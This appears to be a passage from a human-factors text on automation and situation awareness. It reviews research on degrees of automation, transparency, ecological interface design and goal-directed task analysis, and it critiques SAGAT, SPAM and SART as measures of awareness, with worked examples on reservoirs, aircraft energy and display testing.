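This advantage held only while the automation worked. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions. It also reports that people had better awareness when the computer chose among the options, which fits poorly with the advice to leave decisions to people.

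Limiting software to the early stages doesn't remove the risk either. Endsley and Jones warn against cueing, in which software points to the information it ranks as important, because people may neglect everything else. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), a study of simulated air traffic control, supports this warning. Participants had one aid that highlighted aircraft and another that automated more of conflict detection. Having both could help them notice when the more advanced aid failed, as long as the highlighting was reliable. When the highlighting failed too, they detected fewer failures, apparently because they had relied on it to direct their attention.

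### The decision-support dilemma

Many systems recommend an action and leave a person to approve it, but the recommendation influences the person who is supposed to check it. This problem is called the decision-support dilemma. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, explains that people tend to anchor on a recommendation, starting from it and then gathering information to agree or disagree with it. This makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what they already think.

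Deciding before seeing a program's advice can help a person catch errors. Suppose a person and a program each get 10 of 100 cases wrong, and their errors are independent. On average, both are wrong in 1 case and exactly one of them is wrong in 18. If the person decides first and then compares answers, their answers will differ in those 18 cases, which shows where to look for errors. If the person sees the advice first and always adopts it, all 10 of the program's errors get through with no disagreement to reveal them. The benefit of a separate judgment is usually smaller in practice because real errors are seldom fully independent. For example, one bad sensor can mislead both the person and the program.

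An alternative is to help people understand the situation without recommending an answer. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two kinds of aid with 27 pilots who flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. One display showed where ice was forming, and another told pilots what to do about it. Both improved performance when they were accurate. When the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and performance fell further with the display that gave commands.

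Designers can also build a critiquing system, in which the person proposes a solution first and the software then points out possible problems. Another option is a "what if" tool that predicts the result of an action the person is considering. Both take time, and pilots on a collision course may have only seconds to respond. An aircraft's collision avoidance system therefore tells them to climb or descend, and a display that only helped them think about the conflict would be worse. Withholding recommendations makes the most sense when the person has time to think and access to evidence the software lacks.

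### How much automation is too much?

More automation should help when it works and do more harm when it fails. Christopher Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Linda Onnasch and colleagues summarize the main evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis that Onnasch led. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree means software does more of the work within a stage of a task or takes on later stages. The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive value means the outcome tended to increase with more automation.

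| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three results were statistically significant, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. They give little support to the hope that a medium amount of automation avoids the trade-off, because each increase in automation seemed to bring some risk along with its benefit.

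The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments that compared help with analyzing information to help with choosing an action, with correlations of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommend that people stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters greatly. This advice is sensible, but the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, because the other four provided no recovery data. The meta-analysis also ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so a small difference could count as much as a large one.

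The average for situation awareness combines widely differing results. Awareness worsened with more automation in five experiments and improved in two, while four found no effect. Endsley and Kaber ran both experiments in which awareness improved. One was the 1999 study with the colored boxes. In the other, Kaber and Endsley (2004) combined different levels of automation with regular switches between automatic and manual control, and gave participants a second task. Intermediate levels of automation improved awareness but not performance, which was best with low-level automation. The degree of automation had no clear effect on how well people coped when they returned to manual control.

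### Does the trade-off apply to experts?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the trade-off among professional operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. The operators tested the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized procedure. With more automation, they performed no worse when a valve failed, and their awareness improved on the study's main measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

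Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because the valve failed but the computerized procedure did not. A more capable tool could easily help people manage plant faults as long as the tool itself works. Their second objection is that the main awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study might also have missed a real difference in performance. The operators reported feeling further out of the loop with more automation.

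The first objection seems decisive against using the study to refute the lumberjack effect. But the study still gives designers evidence on whether automation makes operators worse at handling faults in the plant, and in these crews it apparently didn't. Jamieson and Skraaning also object more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory results can't reliably predict how people will perform with complex ones. If they are right, a team can use the meta-analysis to decide what to test but not to predict the result.

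Research on driving suggests that automation's effect on awareness also depends on what people do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews studies of automation that controlled only speed and distance, and of automation that did most of the driving. With either type, awareness could improve if drivers watched their surroundings, but it deteriorated if they did other things. Drivers may not notice the deterioration. Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 percent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 percent reported more complacency. She suggests that awareness becomes more variable, improving when drivers look around and worsening when their minds wander.

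### When control changes hands

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the software does as circumstances change. It might take over a pilot's radio tuning during a difficult approach and return it afterwards, which keeps the pilot involved in the task some of the time. But every transfer gives the pilot something new to keep track of.

One design choice is whether the operator or the software decides when to automate a task. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 US Army aviators do four tasks at once: tracking a moving target, managing fuel, responding to lights and following radio instructions. Software estimated their workload from the demands of the tasks and selected tasks to automate. In half of the sessions, the aviators decided whether to accept the software's suggestions, and in the other half it automated the tasks without their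 approval.

The aviators scored better on SAGAT questions about comprehension when they controlled the transfer. They also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated, which the researchers interpret as better-calibrated trust. This result is ambiguous, because someone losing awareness of the task would also look at it less. Asking for consent takes time and attention, and it is useless if the pilot is unconscious. A reasonable rule is to ask by default and reserve forced takeovers for emergencies.

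Returning control to a person is usually harder than handing it to the software, because the person may have lost track of the task. Ballas (1992) studied pilots who did a task only intermittently and found that the interface style affected how smoothly they resumed it. The operator needs to know what the software was trying to do, what has changed and how soon they have to act. An alert reading "Autopilot off" includes none of this, but "Autopilot off: right engine losing power, aircraft turning right" at least describes the problem.

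Endsley's 2017 paper adds another choice, granularity of control, which is how detailed the operator's instructions are. From most to least detailed, a drone operator can steer by hand, select a prepared play, as the commander of the 100-robot swarm did, or set a goal such as "search this valley" and let the drone work out the rest. With broader instructions, the operator does less work but knows less about how the system will carry them out. Endsley and Jones similarly advise against letting operators queue long sequences of tasks, because they may stop following the sequence once it is running.

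### Modes and limits

Each new way of sharing work tends to add a mode, and modes quickly become hard to learn as their number grows. With *n* modes, there are up to *n*(*n* − 1) changes from one mode to another, so 4 modes allow up to 12 changes and 8 allow up to 56. Endsley and Jones recommend having few modes, making the current one obvious and giving similar functions consistent behavior. These rules would reduce mode errors like the one that probably occurred at Strasbourg. Designers should check most carefully the changes that the software makes by itself, because the operator took no action that they could remember.

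Endsley's 2017 guidelines for human-autonomy systems combine these rules with advice on managing complexity by minimizing branches in the system's logic and matching its functions to users' goals and mental models. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley argues that the older problems remain as long as people have to compensate for AI's shortcomings. AI can also add a new one, because a system that keeps learning may change after its users have formed a mental model of it.

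Operators also need to see how close the automation is to the limit of what it can handle. An autopilot using 90 percent of its available correction may hold an aircraft as steady as one using 10 percent. If the display shows only that the flight is steady, the pilot cannot tell when the autopilot is close to its limit.

### Does showing more of the automation help?

Transparency is the degree to which an interface shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. It is an obvious remedy for inadequate feedback and could also help people check the system's decisions. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of transparency, which correspond to Endsley's levels of awareness. The table applies them to a delivery drone.

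| Transparency level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goal, plan and current action | "Flying to the clinic by the river route" |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it is working under | "Wind too strong on the direct route" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "Arriving at 14:20 with 15 to 25 percent battery" |

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which software recommended plans for unmanned vehicles. When the software also showed its reasons, participants' correct use of its advice rose by 11 percent and their correct rejection of bad advice rose by 12 percent. When it added predictions and uncertainty, correct use rose by only another 2 percent, but correct rejection rose by another 14 percent. Showing uncertainty therefore seems most useful for helping people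 recognize bad advice, where the decision-support dilemma does the most harm.

Van de Merwe and colleagues (2024) reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to improve awareness and performance when people supervised a system or responded to its proposals, generally without adding to their workload. But results varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. The National Academies also found mixed results on workload. Most of the studies it cites reported no increase, but Kunze and colleagues (2019) found that displaying uncertainty helped people take over from automation but increased their workload.

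Vogl and colleagues found a clearer drawback. In half of their sessions, the display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions. With this display, the aviators responded less well to the lights and were much less efficient at managing the four tasks together. They also scored lower on SAGAT questions about comprehension and projection, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers concluded that transparency increased workload, but the evidence for this is mainly the worse performance. The aviators did not rate their workload higher, and their heart and pupil measurements did not differ significantly.

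Vogl and colleagues' recommendation to hide this information by default and provide it on demand is too broad as general advice. They tested a simplified cockpit with four simultaneous tasks, which left people little attention for another source of information. They also didn't measure whether the aviators caught the automation's mistakes, and helping people catch them is one of the main reasons to make automation transparent. Someone with several minutes to check a single proposal could benefit from the same details. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, found in simulations that the effects of transparency also depend on how much the person and the software rely on each other to do the work.

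A designer can make automation easier to monitor by putting the most important information where the operator already looks. On the 747, a small mark on the main flight display could have shown how much correction the autopilot was applying to keep the wings level. Once the mark began to move, the pilot could have opened a separate page for the details.

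## Ecological interface design as an alternative

Ecological interface design (EID) displays the constraints that govern a system, so that people can reason about events nobody anticipated. It tries to make displays depend less on a pilot or an analyst thinking to ask for each piece of information, such as how hard the 747's autopilot was working. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out its theory in a 1992 article. The National Research Council's *Defining Requirements and Design* (2007) traces the underlying analysis to Rasmussen's work on nuclear accidents, in which operators often faced situations that their training, procedures and displays did not cover.

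The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that people directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. A driver, for example, can see where on the road the car can safely go. But Vicente and Rasmussen point out that the properties that matter most in complex technical systems, such as chemical plants, are invisible to the unaided eye, and that a separate indicator for each sensor doesn't reveal them either.

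### Describing the system from purpose to parts

EID begins with a work domain analysis, in which analysts describe the system people work on before they examine those people's tasks. They usually arrange the description as an abstraction hierarchy with five levels. The table shows these levels for a small water reservoir.

| Level | What it describes | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why the system exists | Supply a village without running dry or overflowing |
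| Abstract function | Laws and priorities | Water that enters must leave or stay in the tank |
| Generalized function | Processes | Filling, storing and delivering water |
| Physical function | What the equipment can do | The inlet valve can pass up to 12 liters per second |
| Physical form | Location, size and appearance | The tank's shape and the positions of its valves |

An operator can move up the hierarchy to see why something is there and down to see how the system does it. If the inlet valve jams, the operator can move up to see which process has stopped and which purpose is at risk, then back down to find other equipment that could do the job.

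Because the hierarchy contains no tasks, an analyst can draw it up for a system that nobody has operated yet. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as a representation that supports any task and any route to the system's purposes.

### A leak that no single reading reveals

Suppose 10 liters per second flow into the reservoir and 7 flow out through the supply pipe. The level gauge shows that the stored water is increasing by 1 liter per second. All three readings look healthy, but conservation of mass requires that

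loss = inflow − outflow − change in storage = 10 − 7 − 1 = 2 liters per second.

An ecological display could draw one arrow for the change that the two flows imply (+3) and another beside it for the measured change (+1). When nothing is wrong, the arrows are the same length. They would differ if there were a leak, an unrecorded open drain or a failed meter, so the designer doesn't have to anticipate each cause.

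A GDTA of the same job would probably include the goal of keeping enough water in the tank and the decision "How will the level change?" The requirements would then include both flows, the current volume and the time until the tank is full. With 3,600 liters of room left, a prediction based on the flows gives 20 minutes, and one based on how fast the gauge is rising gives an hour. A designer who showed only one of these predictions would meet the requirement but hide the leak. The analysis would list the missing water if an expert had dealt with a leak or if the interviewer asked how operators know that the readings agree, but the GDTA procedure doesn't guarantee either.

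### Skills, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what to display. To decide how to display it, EID uses Rasmussen's distinction between three ways people control their actions. Skill-based behavior is practiced and nearly automatic, such as easing a valve open while watching the level. In rule-based behavior, a familiar sign triggers a known response. Knowledge-based behavior is reasoning from an understanding of the system, which people need when they have no rule for what is happening.

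*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) derives three design principles from this distinction. People should be able to act directly on the display, each constraint should have one consistent visual cue, and the display as a whole should represent the abstraction hierarchy. *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design* (Rasmussen and Vicente) adds that an interface should support all three kinds of behavior without forcing people into more demanding thought than the task requires.

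A new operator can follow the rule "if the reservoir's arrows differ, call for help" without any calculation, and an experienced one can use the same arrows to work out which part of the balance is wrong. The rule is also more dependable than one based on a fixed level, since it holds whether the tank is nearly full or nearly empty.

These principles leave the designer a lot of freedom. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), an essay by a contributor to the approach, argues that EID has no characteristic appearance because it is a process for exploring a field of work. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications of EID and found that they used the framework in different ways, so a good result for one "ecological" display is limited evidence for another.

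### What each analysis finds

GDTA starts from experts' goals and decisions, while EID starts from the system's constraints to cover events that the experts have never faced. For much of the reservoir display, the two methods lead to the same design.

| Information | GDTA | Work domain analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow, outflow and volume | Yes | Yes |
| Time until the tank is full | Yes, as a projection | The balance needed to calculate it |
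| Water unaccounted for | If someone thinks of leaks or faulty meters | Yes, from conservation of mass |
| Tomorrow's demand | Yes, if it affects a decision | If the analyst treats the village as part of the system |
| When a repair crew could arrive | Yes, if the operator sends the crew | Only if the analyst includes repairs |
| Which of two problems to handle first | The information for deciding | The purposes each problem threatens |

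The contents of the lower rows depend on where the analyst draws the system boundary. If the boundary is the tank wall, the analysis will cover the water well but omit the repair crew.

Mulder, Borst and van Paassen (2017), in *Designing for Situation Awareness – Aviation Perspective*, argue that researchers on situation awareness have concentrated on what operators are aware of and too little on what the situation is. Their example is an aircraft approaching a runway slightly too high and too slow. The pilot may correctly answer an experimenter's questions about altitude and speed and still not realize that lowering the nose can correct both errors by exchanging height for speed.

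The physics is simple enough to put on a display. An aircraft's mechanical energy, divided by its weight, is

*h* + *v*²/2*g*,

where *h* is height, *v* is speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The second term is about 250 meters at 70 meters per second and 222 meters at 66. An aircraft flying 4 meters per second too slowly is therefore short of the energy in about 28 meters of height. If it is also 28 meters above its path, its total energy is right, and the pilot can correct both errors with the control column. If it is 28 meters below the path, it needs more thrust. Van Paassen and colleagues describe energy as a better basis for such a display than altitude and speed alone, since the throttle changes the total and the column divides it between height and speed.

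This is a fair criticism of shallow SA questions, but Endsley's definition covers the case. Knowing that the two errors cancel is Level 2 awareness, and an analyst who kept asking pilots why they need their speed and altitude might well discover this. An ecological analyst who knows the physics discovers it more reliably.

### Tests in simulators

Much of the early evidence comes from DURESS, a simulated plant in which people control the flow and temperature of water in two heated tanks. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month experiment with an updated version. One group used an ecological interface and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started the plant, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults. Overall, the group with the ecological interface detected faults faster, diagnosed them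 more accurately and recovered from them faster, although individuals differed substantially. The benefit is unlikely to have been just novelty, because the experiment was unusually long, but DURESS is far simpler than a real plant.

The National Research Council describes a large overview display for a power plant control room, which Roth and colleagues (2001) organized around the plant's functions. Compared with an overview that copied the plant's physical layout, it improved teams' identification of target events by 24 percent and their diagnosis of disturbances by 27 percent.

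The closest test of EID's central claim is *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008), which used a full simulator of a Swedish-type boiling water reactor and six licensed crews from an identical plant. The study compared three sets of displays for the turbine side of the plant: computerized copies of the old wall panels, an improved version with some graphics and small trend charts, and ecological displays. Each crew worked through six scenarios, three that plant procedures could resolve and three with unfamiliar faults that no procedure covered. An expert scored each turbine operator's actions against solutions written beforehand.

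The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in the five to ten minutes before the first alarm in scenarios without a procedure. After the alarm, operators did about equally well with all three displays, even when they had no procedure to follow. Lau and colleagues had expected ecological displays to help there too, since that is when operators have to solve the problem. The difference between conditions was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) and accounted for 12 percent of the variation in scores.

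This is encouraging for a method meant to help people notice the unexpected, but the sample is small. Each operator faced one unfamiliar scenario with each type of display, so the favorable result rests on 18 short monitoring periods. The researchers also adjusted the scores for workload, which is debatable because the displays themselves affected workload, and the adjustment may have distorted the comparison between them.

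Burns and colleagues (2008) reported the situation awareness results from the same experiment. Ecological displays improved operators' awareness in the scenarios without procedures, mainly before the first alarm. They did not improve it consistently elsewhere, and operators sometimes scored worse on a single measure. The researchers suggested adding task-based displays for situations that procedures cover.

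In a thesis from the same research program, *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Kwok (2007) drew a more cautious conclusion. Based on three measures of awareness, Kwok concluded that operators with ecological displays reached levels comparable to those with traditional ones. The two accounts are compatible if a benefit limited to one condition disappears in an overall comparison. Kwok expects awareness to improve with more training. This is plausible because the crews had only about seven hours of training, compared with years of using conventional displays, but nobody in the experiment had enough practice to test it.

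More recent work on submarine control rooms also produced mixed results. In a doctoral thesis, Fay compared an ecological interface called GIST with another new design, Mashup. People using GIST were better at working out where other vessels were relative to the submarine, while Mashup was better for some other tasks. Fay inferred that each interface did best at what its design process had emphasized, and proposed combining EID with user-centered design.

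### Cost, sensors and blind spots

Critics of EID usually complain that it takes too much work, and its supporters largely agree. Mulder and colleagues call it difficult, sometimes tedious and easy to get wrong. They spent several years on a display for pilots who keep their own distance from other aircraft without an air traffic controller. The display marks the combinations of speed and heading that would lead to a conflict.

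The National Research Council replies that a team can benefit from a rough, high-level analysis and add detail as the design develops. This answers the objection for a plant with thousands of components, where most of the work is listing them. It helps less when the hard part is finding the right way to represent the problem, as it was for the pilots' display.

Ecological displays also depend heavily on sensors, because an error in any reading affects every relation calculated from it. If the reservoir's three readings could each be wrong by 0.5 liters per second, the true loss could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5. The display would still show that water was missing, but with errors that large, operators could not tell a smaller leak of 1 liter per second from no leak. A single faulty meter could also produce a false leak. If the real inflow were 8 and the meter read 10, the arrows would look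 the same as they do for a real leak.

Defenders can reply that the mismatch exposes the faulty meter, which a row of separate gauges would not. The operator can then close both valves. If the volume keeps falling, the tank is leaking, and if it stays constant, one of the flow meters is probably wrong. This defense is convincing when the display presents the gap as a disagreement between readings, but not when the designer labels it "leak: 2 liters per second".

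GDTA's corresponding weakness is that it can miss what the experts overlook. Asking them about hypothetical failures helps, but only with failures that someone has thought of.

Ecological analysts can also miss things when they build models on conservation laws. In early versions of the pilots' display, the team assumed that an aircraft could turn instantly, so a pilot who chose a heading just outside the marked zone could still end up in a conflict because the real turn took time. The team later corrected the zone by assuming a normal turn.

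### Choosing one or both

EID is the better starting point when well-understood laws govern the system, sensors measure most of the important quantities, and an unanticipated fault could be disastrous. GDTA is better when the difficulty is setting priorities, coordinating people or choosing among familiar responses. Many control rooms need both. The experiment with the Swedish crews suggests using ecological displays to monitor for surprises and task-based displays to carry out procedures.

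A team without the resources for two full analyses could finish its GDTA and then ask an engineer, for each Level 1 requirement, which other readings it should agree with. For the reservoir, the engineer would get to the mass balance within minutes. This would catch some of the relations that experts take for granted, though it would not replace a work domain analysis.

The laws don't have to be physical. A computer network has a balance much like the reservoir's. If a router receives 1,000 packets of data in a second, forwards 900 and adds 60 to its queue, it has lost 40. *Ecological interface design and computer network management* (Duez and Vicente, 2005) applied EID to such networks, where the model has to keep changing because people constantly add and remove devices.

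Constraints can also come from human rules. The National Research Council describes a timeline for military airlift planners, who previously had to gather data from several tables. The timeline shows each mission against airfield opening hours, the duration of diplomatic clearances and the crew's required rest. Planners performed significantly better with the timeline than with the old system.

The approach works less well when the rules only partly describe what happens. Woods and colleagues rank monitored processes by how definitively people can model them, with engineered systems first, the human body next and organizations last. A military unit, for example, may deploy in a way that contradicts its doctrine. A display can show what the doctrine prescribes, but a departure from it could be a mistake, a deception or a sensible response to the terrain.

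An ecological display can therefore still show the limits that people have imposed on a system that follows no known law. If an AI agent has a budget of $50 and has spent $40, the display can show that $10 remains. But it has no equivalent of the reservoir's +3 arrow, because no equation gives the amount a properly working agent would have spent by then.

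## Testing whether a design improves awareness

Burns and colleagues measured both what operators knew and what they did, which let them identify the scenarios where ecological displays helped. A design team also needs to measure the two separately. The best-known measures of awareness, SAGAT, SPAM and SART, can rank the same two displays differently.

### SAGAT, SPAM and SART

In SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, experimenters freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator questions. They then check the answers against the simulator's records. The questions, called queries, come from the GDTA. If the chart lists the time until a generator runs out of fuel as a Level 3 requirement, the query is "When will the generator run out?"

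*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, collects the usual rules for the procedure. Operators first need three to five practice runs. The first freeze comes at least three minutes into the scenario, and later ones follow at random intervals of three to six minutes. Each scenario needs at least two or three freezes, and each freeze should include about 10 to 15 queries and last no more than two minutes. Researchers should score the three levels of situation awareness separately.

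In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator keeps working with the screens on while answering questions. The experimenter signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the experimenter times the answer. A quick correct answer suggests that the operator already knew it or knew exactly where to look. SPAM suits testing requirements with a time limit, such as being able to name within ten seconds every service that has no backup.

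SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, is a questionnaire that operators fill in after the task. They give ten ratings from 1 to 7, which cover their understanding of the situation (*U*), the demands on their attention (*D*) and the attention they had available (*S*). The score is

*U* − (*D* − *S*).

Suppose an operator's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 9 for demand and 20 for available attention. The SART score is 15 − 9 + 20 = 26. On a busier night the demand ratings add up to 18 and the others stay the same, so the score drops to 17, although the operator reports understanding the situation just as well. This is why critics say that SART largely measures workload.

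Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, advise military testers to choose a measure according to what the system is for. If the system only has to avoid harming awareness, an established questionnaire may be enough. If its purpose is to improve awareness, testers should use objective queries and compare the new system with the one it replaces. Stopping a live exercise to ask questions is unrealistic and can be dangerous, so they suggest a short separate test in a simulator.

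### Endsley's comparisons of the measures

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Endsley compared self-ratings with SAGAT and SPAM. A few studies found moderate correlations between SART and the objective measures, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley attributes this to people rating how confident and how busy they feel, because they can't know what they have missed. Confidence is still worth measuring alongside SAGAT, since an operator who is confident but wrong sees little reason to check.

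Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis compared SAGAT with SPAM.

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that found an expected difference in awareness | 85.5% of 152 | 64% |
| Studies in which the questions harmed performance or raised workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Average correlation with performance, counting only significant or nearly significant results | 0.46 | 0.41 |

SAGAT's figure in the top row rose to 94 percent in the 64 studies that followed the procedure closely and had enough participants. These results favor SAGAT, but Endsley invented it. The top row also depends on the researchers' expectations being right. If two displays are equally good, the study counts against a measure that correctly finds no difference. If researchers tend not to publish comparisons that found no difference, the percentages are too high for both measures.

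The bottom row has a more serious problem, which Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) describe in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*. Endsley left out correlations that weren't at least close to statistical significance. The median study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on the one-tailed test Endsley used, so an average of mostly significant results will be fairly high. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers, the overall correlation across the measures fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

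Endsley also gave a study the full score for predicting performance if any one of its correlations was significant. With a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, a single test has a 41 percent chance of reaching significance, but the chance that at least one of three independent tests will do so is about 80 percent.

At the lower figure, awareness accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 21 percent at the higher one. The lower figure is also imprecise, because ten of the papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. The relationship still seems real, since *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association with task performance. But a designer can't assume that a display which raises awareness will also raise performance,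 partly because skilled operators may be better at both maintaining awareness and performing the task.

### Do freezes test memory?

SAGAT freezes the simulation and blanks the screens, so operators have to answer its queries from memory. Critics object that people don't memorize what they can look up. An operator who checks the fuel gauge whenever it matters may be unable to give the reading during a freeze, yet be in full control of the situation. Nadine Sarter and David Woods also argued in 1995 that stopping the simulation may disturb the awareness that researchers want to measure, and that the queries may prompt people to recall things they weren't thinking about.

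Endsley's 2021 review found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which is good evidence that SAGAT doesn't simply measure how good people's memories are. The finding doesn't settle whether people choose to remember less when a display makes information easy to find. People could therefore score worse on SAGAT with a display that removes a requisite memory trap than with the one it replaced.

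SPAM avoids that problem because people can look at the screen. However, they can put off a question until they are less busy, so the answers tend to come from easier moments, and SPAM scores correlate with workload. A team that suspects a memory effect could use SAGAT in some sessions and SPAM in others. If people do worse on SAGAT with the new display but answer SPAM questions faster, they are probably relying on the screen instead of their memory. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often they will have to act without looking at the screen.

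### Brain signals and eye movements

A measure that needed no questions would avoid the argument about freezes. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Endsley co-wrote, reports an experiment that recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG) from 29 people as they did simulated cockpit tasks. An index of engagement calculated from the EEG predicted their SAGAT scores, even after the researchers allowed for workload, task difficulty and performance. Blood oxygen in the brain, tracked with near-infrared light, showed no correlation with awareness. When participants only monitored the automation, their SAGAT scores were about half as high as when they did the tasks themselves.

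In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), by Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark, 31 people did similar tasks while wearing six kinds of sensor. The researchers froze the simulation 12 times and each time asked 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91 that they had developed with a GDTA. They then built models to predict the scores from the sensor data. When tested on data they had not seen, the models predicted 36 percent of the variation in total awareness scores, 14 percent for Level 1, none for Level 2 and 26 percent for Level 3.

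Such signals might eventually warn that an operator is losing track of events. They are much less useful for comparing displays, because a designer needs to know which facts people missed or misunderstood.

### A worked comparison of two displays

Suppose 20 specialists test the redesigned screens for the FAA maintenance center. Each works through one scenario with the old screens and a similar one with the new screens, and half start with the new ones. The experimenters freeze each scenario three times and ask 12 queries at each freeze, four for each level of situation awareness. That gives 20 × 3 × 4 = 240 answers per level for each set of screens.

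Before the test, the team decides how close an answer has to be to count as correct. A team that set this tolerance after seeing the answers could pick one that favored its own display. The tolerance should depend on the decision that the information supports. If an error of an hour in predicting when a generator will stop wouldn't change when a specialist sends fuel, any answer within an hour is correct. For a generator that burns 15 gallons an hour, the matching tolerance for the fuel level is 15 gallons.

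The invented results might look like this.

| Level | Example of a query | What counts as correct | Old screens | New screens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much fuel does the generator have? | Within 15 gallons | 144 of 240 (60%) | 192 of 240 (80%) | +20 points |
| 2 | Which services have no backup? | All of them and no others | 120 of 240 (50%) | 125 of 240 (52%) | +2 points |
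| 3 | When will the generator run out? | Within an hour | 96 of 240 (40%) | 94 of 240 (39%) | −1 point |

Almost the whole gain from the new screens is at Level 1. The specialists know the readings better, but they are no better at saying which services have no backup or when a generator will stop. They need these facts to decide which outage to deal with first, so their decisions would probably stay the same. The new screens may show the readings more clearly while still leaving people to combine them. If the team added up all the answers, they would miss this, because the totals would be 57 percent for the new screens and 50 percent for the old ones, which looks like a modest general improvement.

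A gain at Level 1 is more valuable when perception is the main problem, as it was for the controller at Haneda.

The team also has to allow for chance. The 240 answers come from only 20 people, and one person's answers tend to be alike, so the team should calculate a single difference for each specialist and average those. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 25 points at every level, the 95 percent confidence interval is the average plus or minus about 12 points. The true gain at Level 1 is probably between 8 and 32 points. At Level 2 the true change could be between a loss of 10 points and a gain of 14, so the test hasn't shown that the displays are equal at that level. Halving the interval would take about 80 specialists, which is nearly impossible in a profession where few people can spare a day.

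### When the same analysis shapes the display and the test

In this example, the contents of the new screens and the test questions both come from the GDTA. Its chart shows that specialists need to know which services have no backup, so the designer puts "NO BACKUP" on the screen and the experimenter asks which services have no backup. This gives the new display an advantage over the old one, whose designers never saw the chart.

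Wattearachchi and colleagues, who tested a tablet display for guiding a robot swarm, set out a four-step framework that is circular because it uses the same SA requirements to design the interface and write the SAGAT queries. Their test can show whether the display gives people the information listed in the requirements, which is useful because many displays would fail even that test. But it can't show whether the list was right, because anything the analysis missed will be absent from both the screen and the queries.

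The test should include queries from the GDTA because, as Endsley could reasonably argue, it is the best available account of what operators need to know, and random questions would measure trivia. But those shouldn't be the only queries. Another analyst who hasn't seen the GDTA chart could write a quarter of the queries from accident reports and interviews about difficult incidents. The experimenters could also include a fault that the chart doesn't cover and see who notices it. If the new display is better only on queries from the chart it was designed from, the team has learned little more than that the display matches the chart.

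### Visual Patient

Visual Patient, developed by anesthesiologists at University Hospital Zurich, is probably the most thoroughly tested display that draws on Endsley's principles. It shows 11 vital signs as changes in an animated figure, which turns purple when blood oxygen is low, shows ice crystals when the patient is cold and opens its eyes when brain activity is high. In *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, Tscholl, Rössler and colleagues (2020) explain that the idea came from cockpit displays that draw the terrain as it would look on a clear day. They based the first version on Endsley's user-centered design principles, a NASA report on organizing information and Wittgenstein's theory of how pictures represent reality, but they don't describe a goal-directed task analysis.

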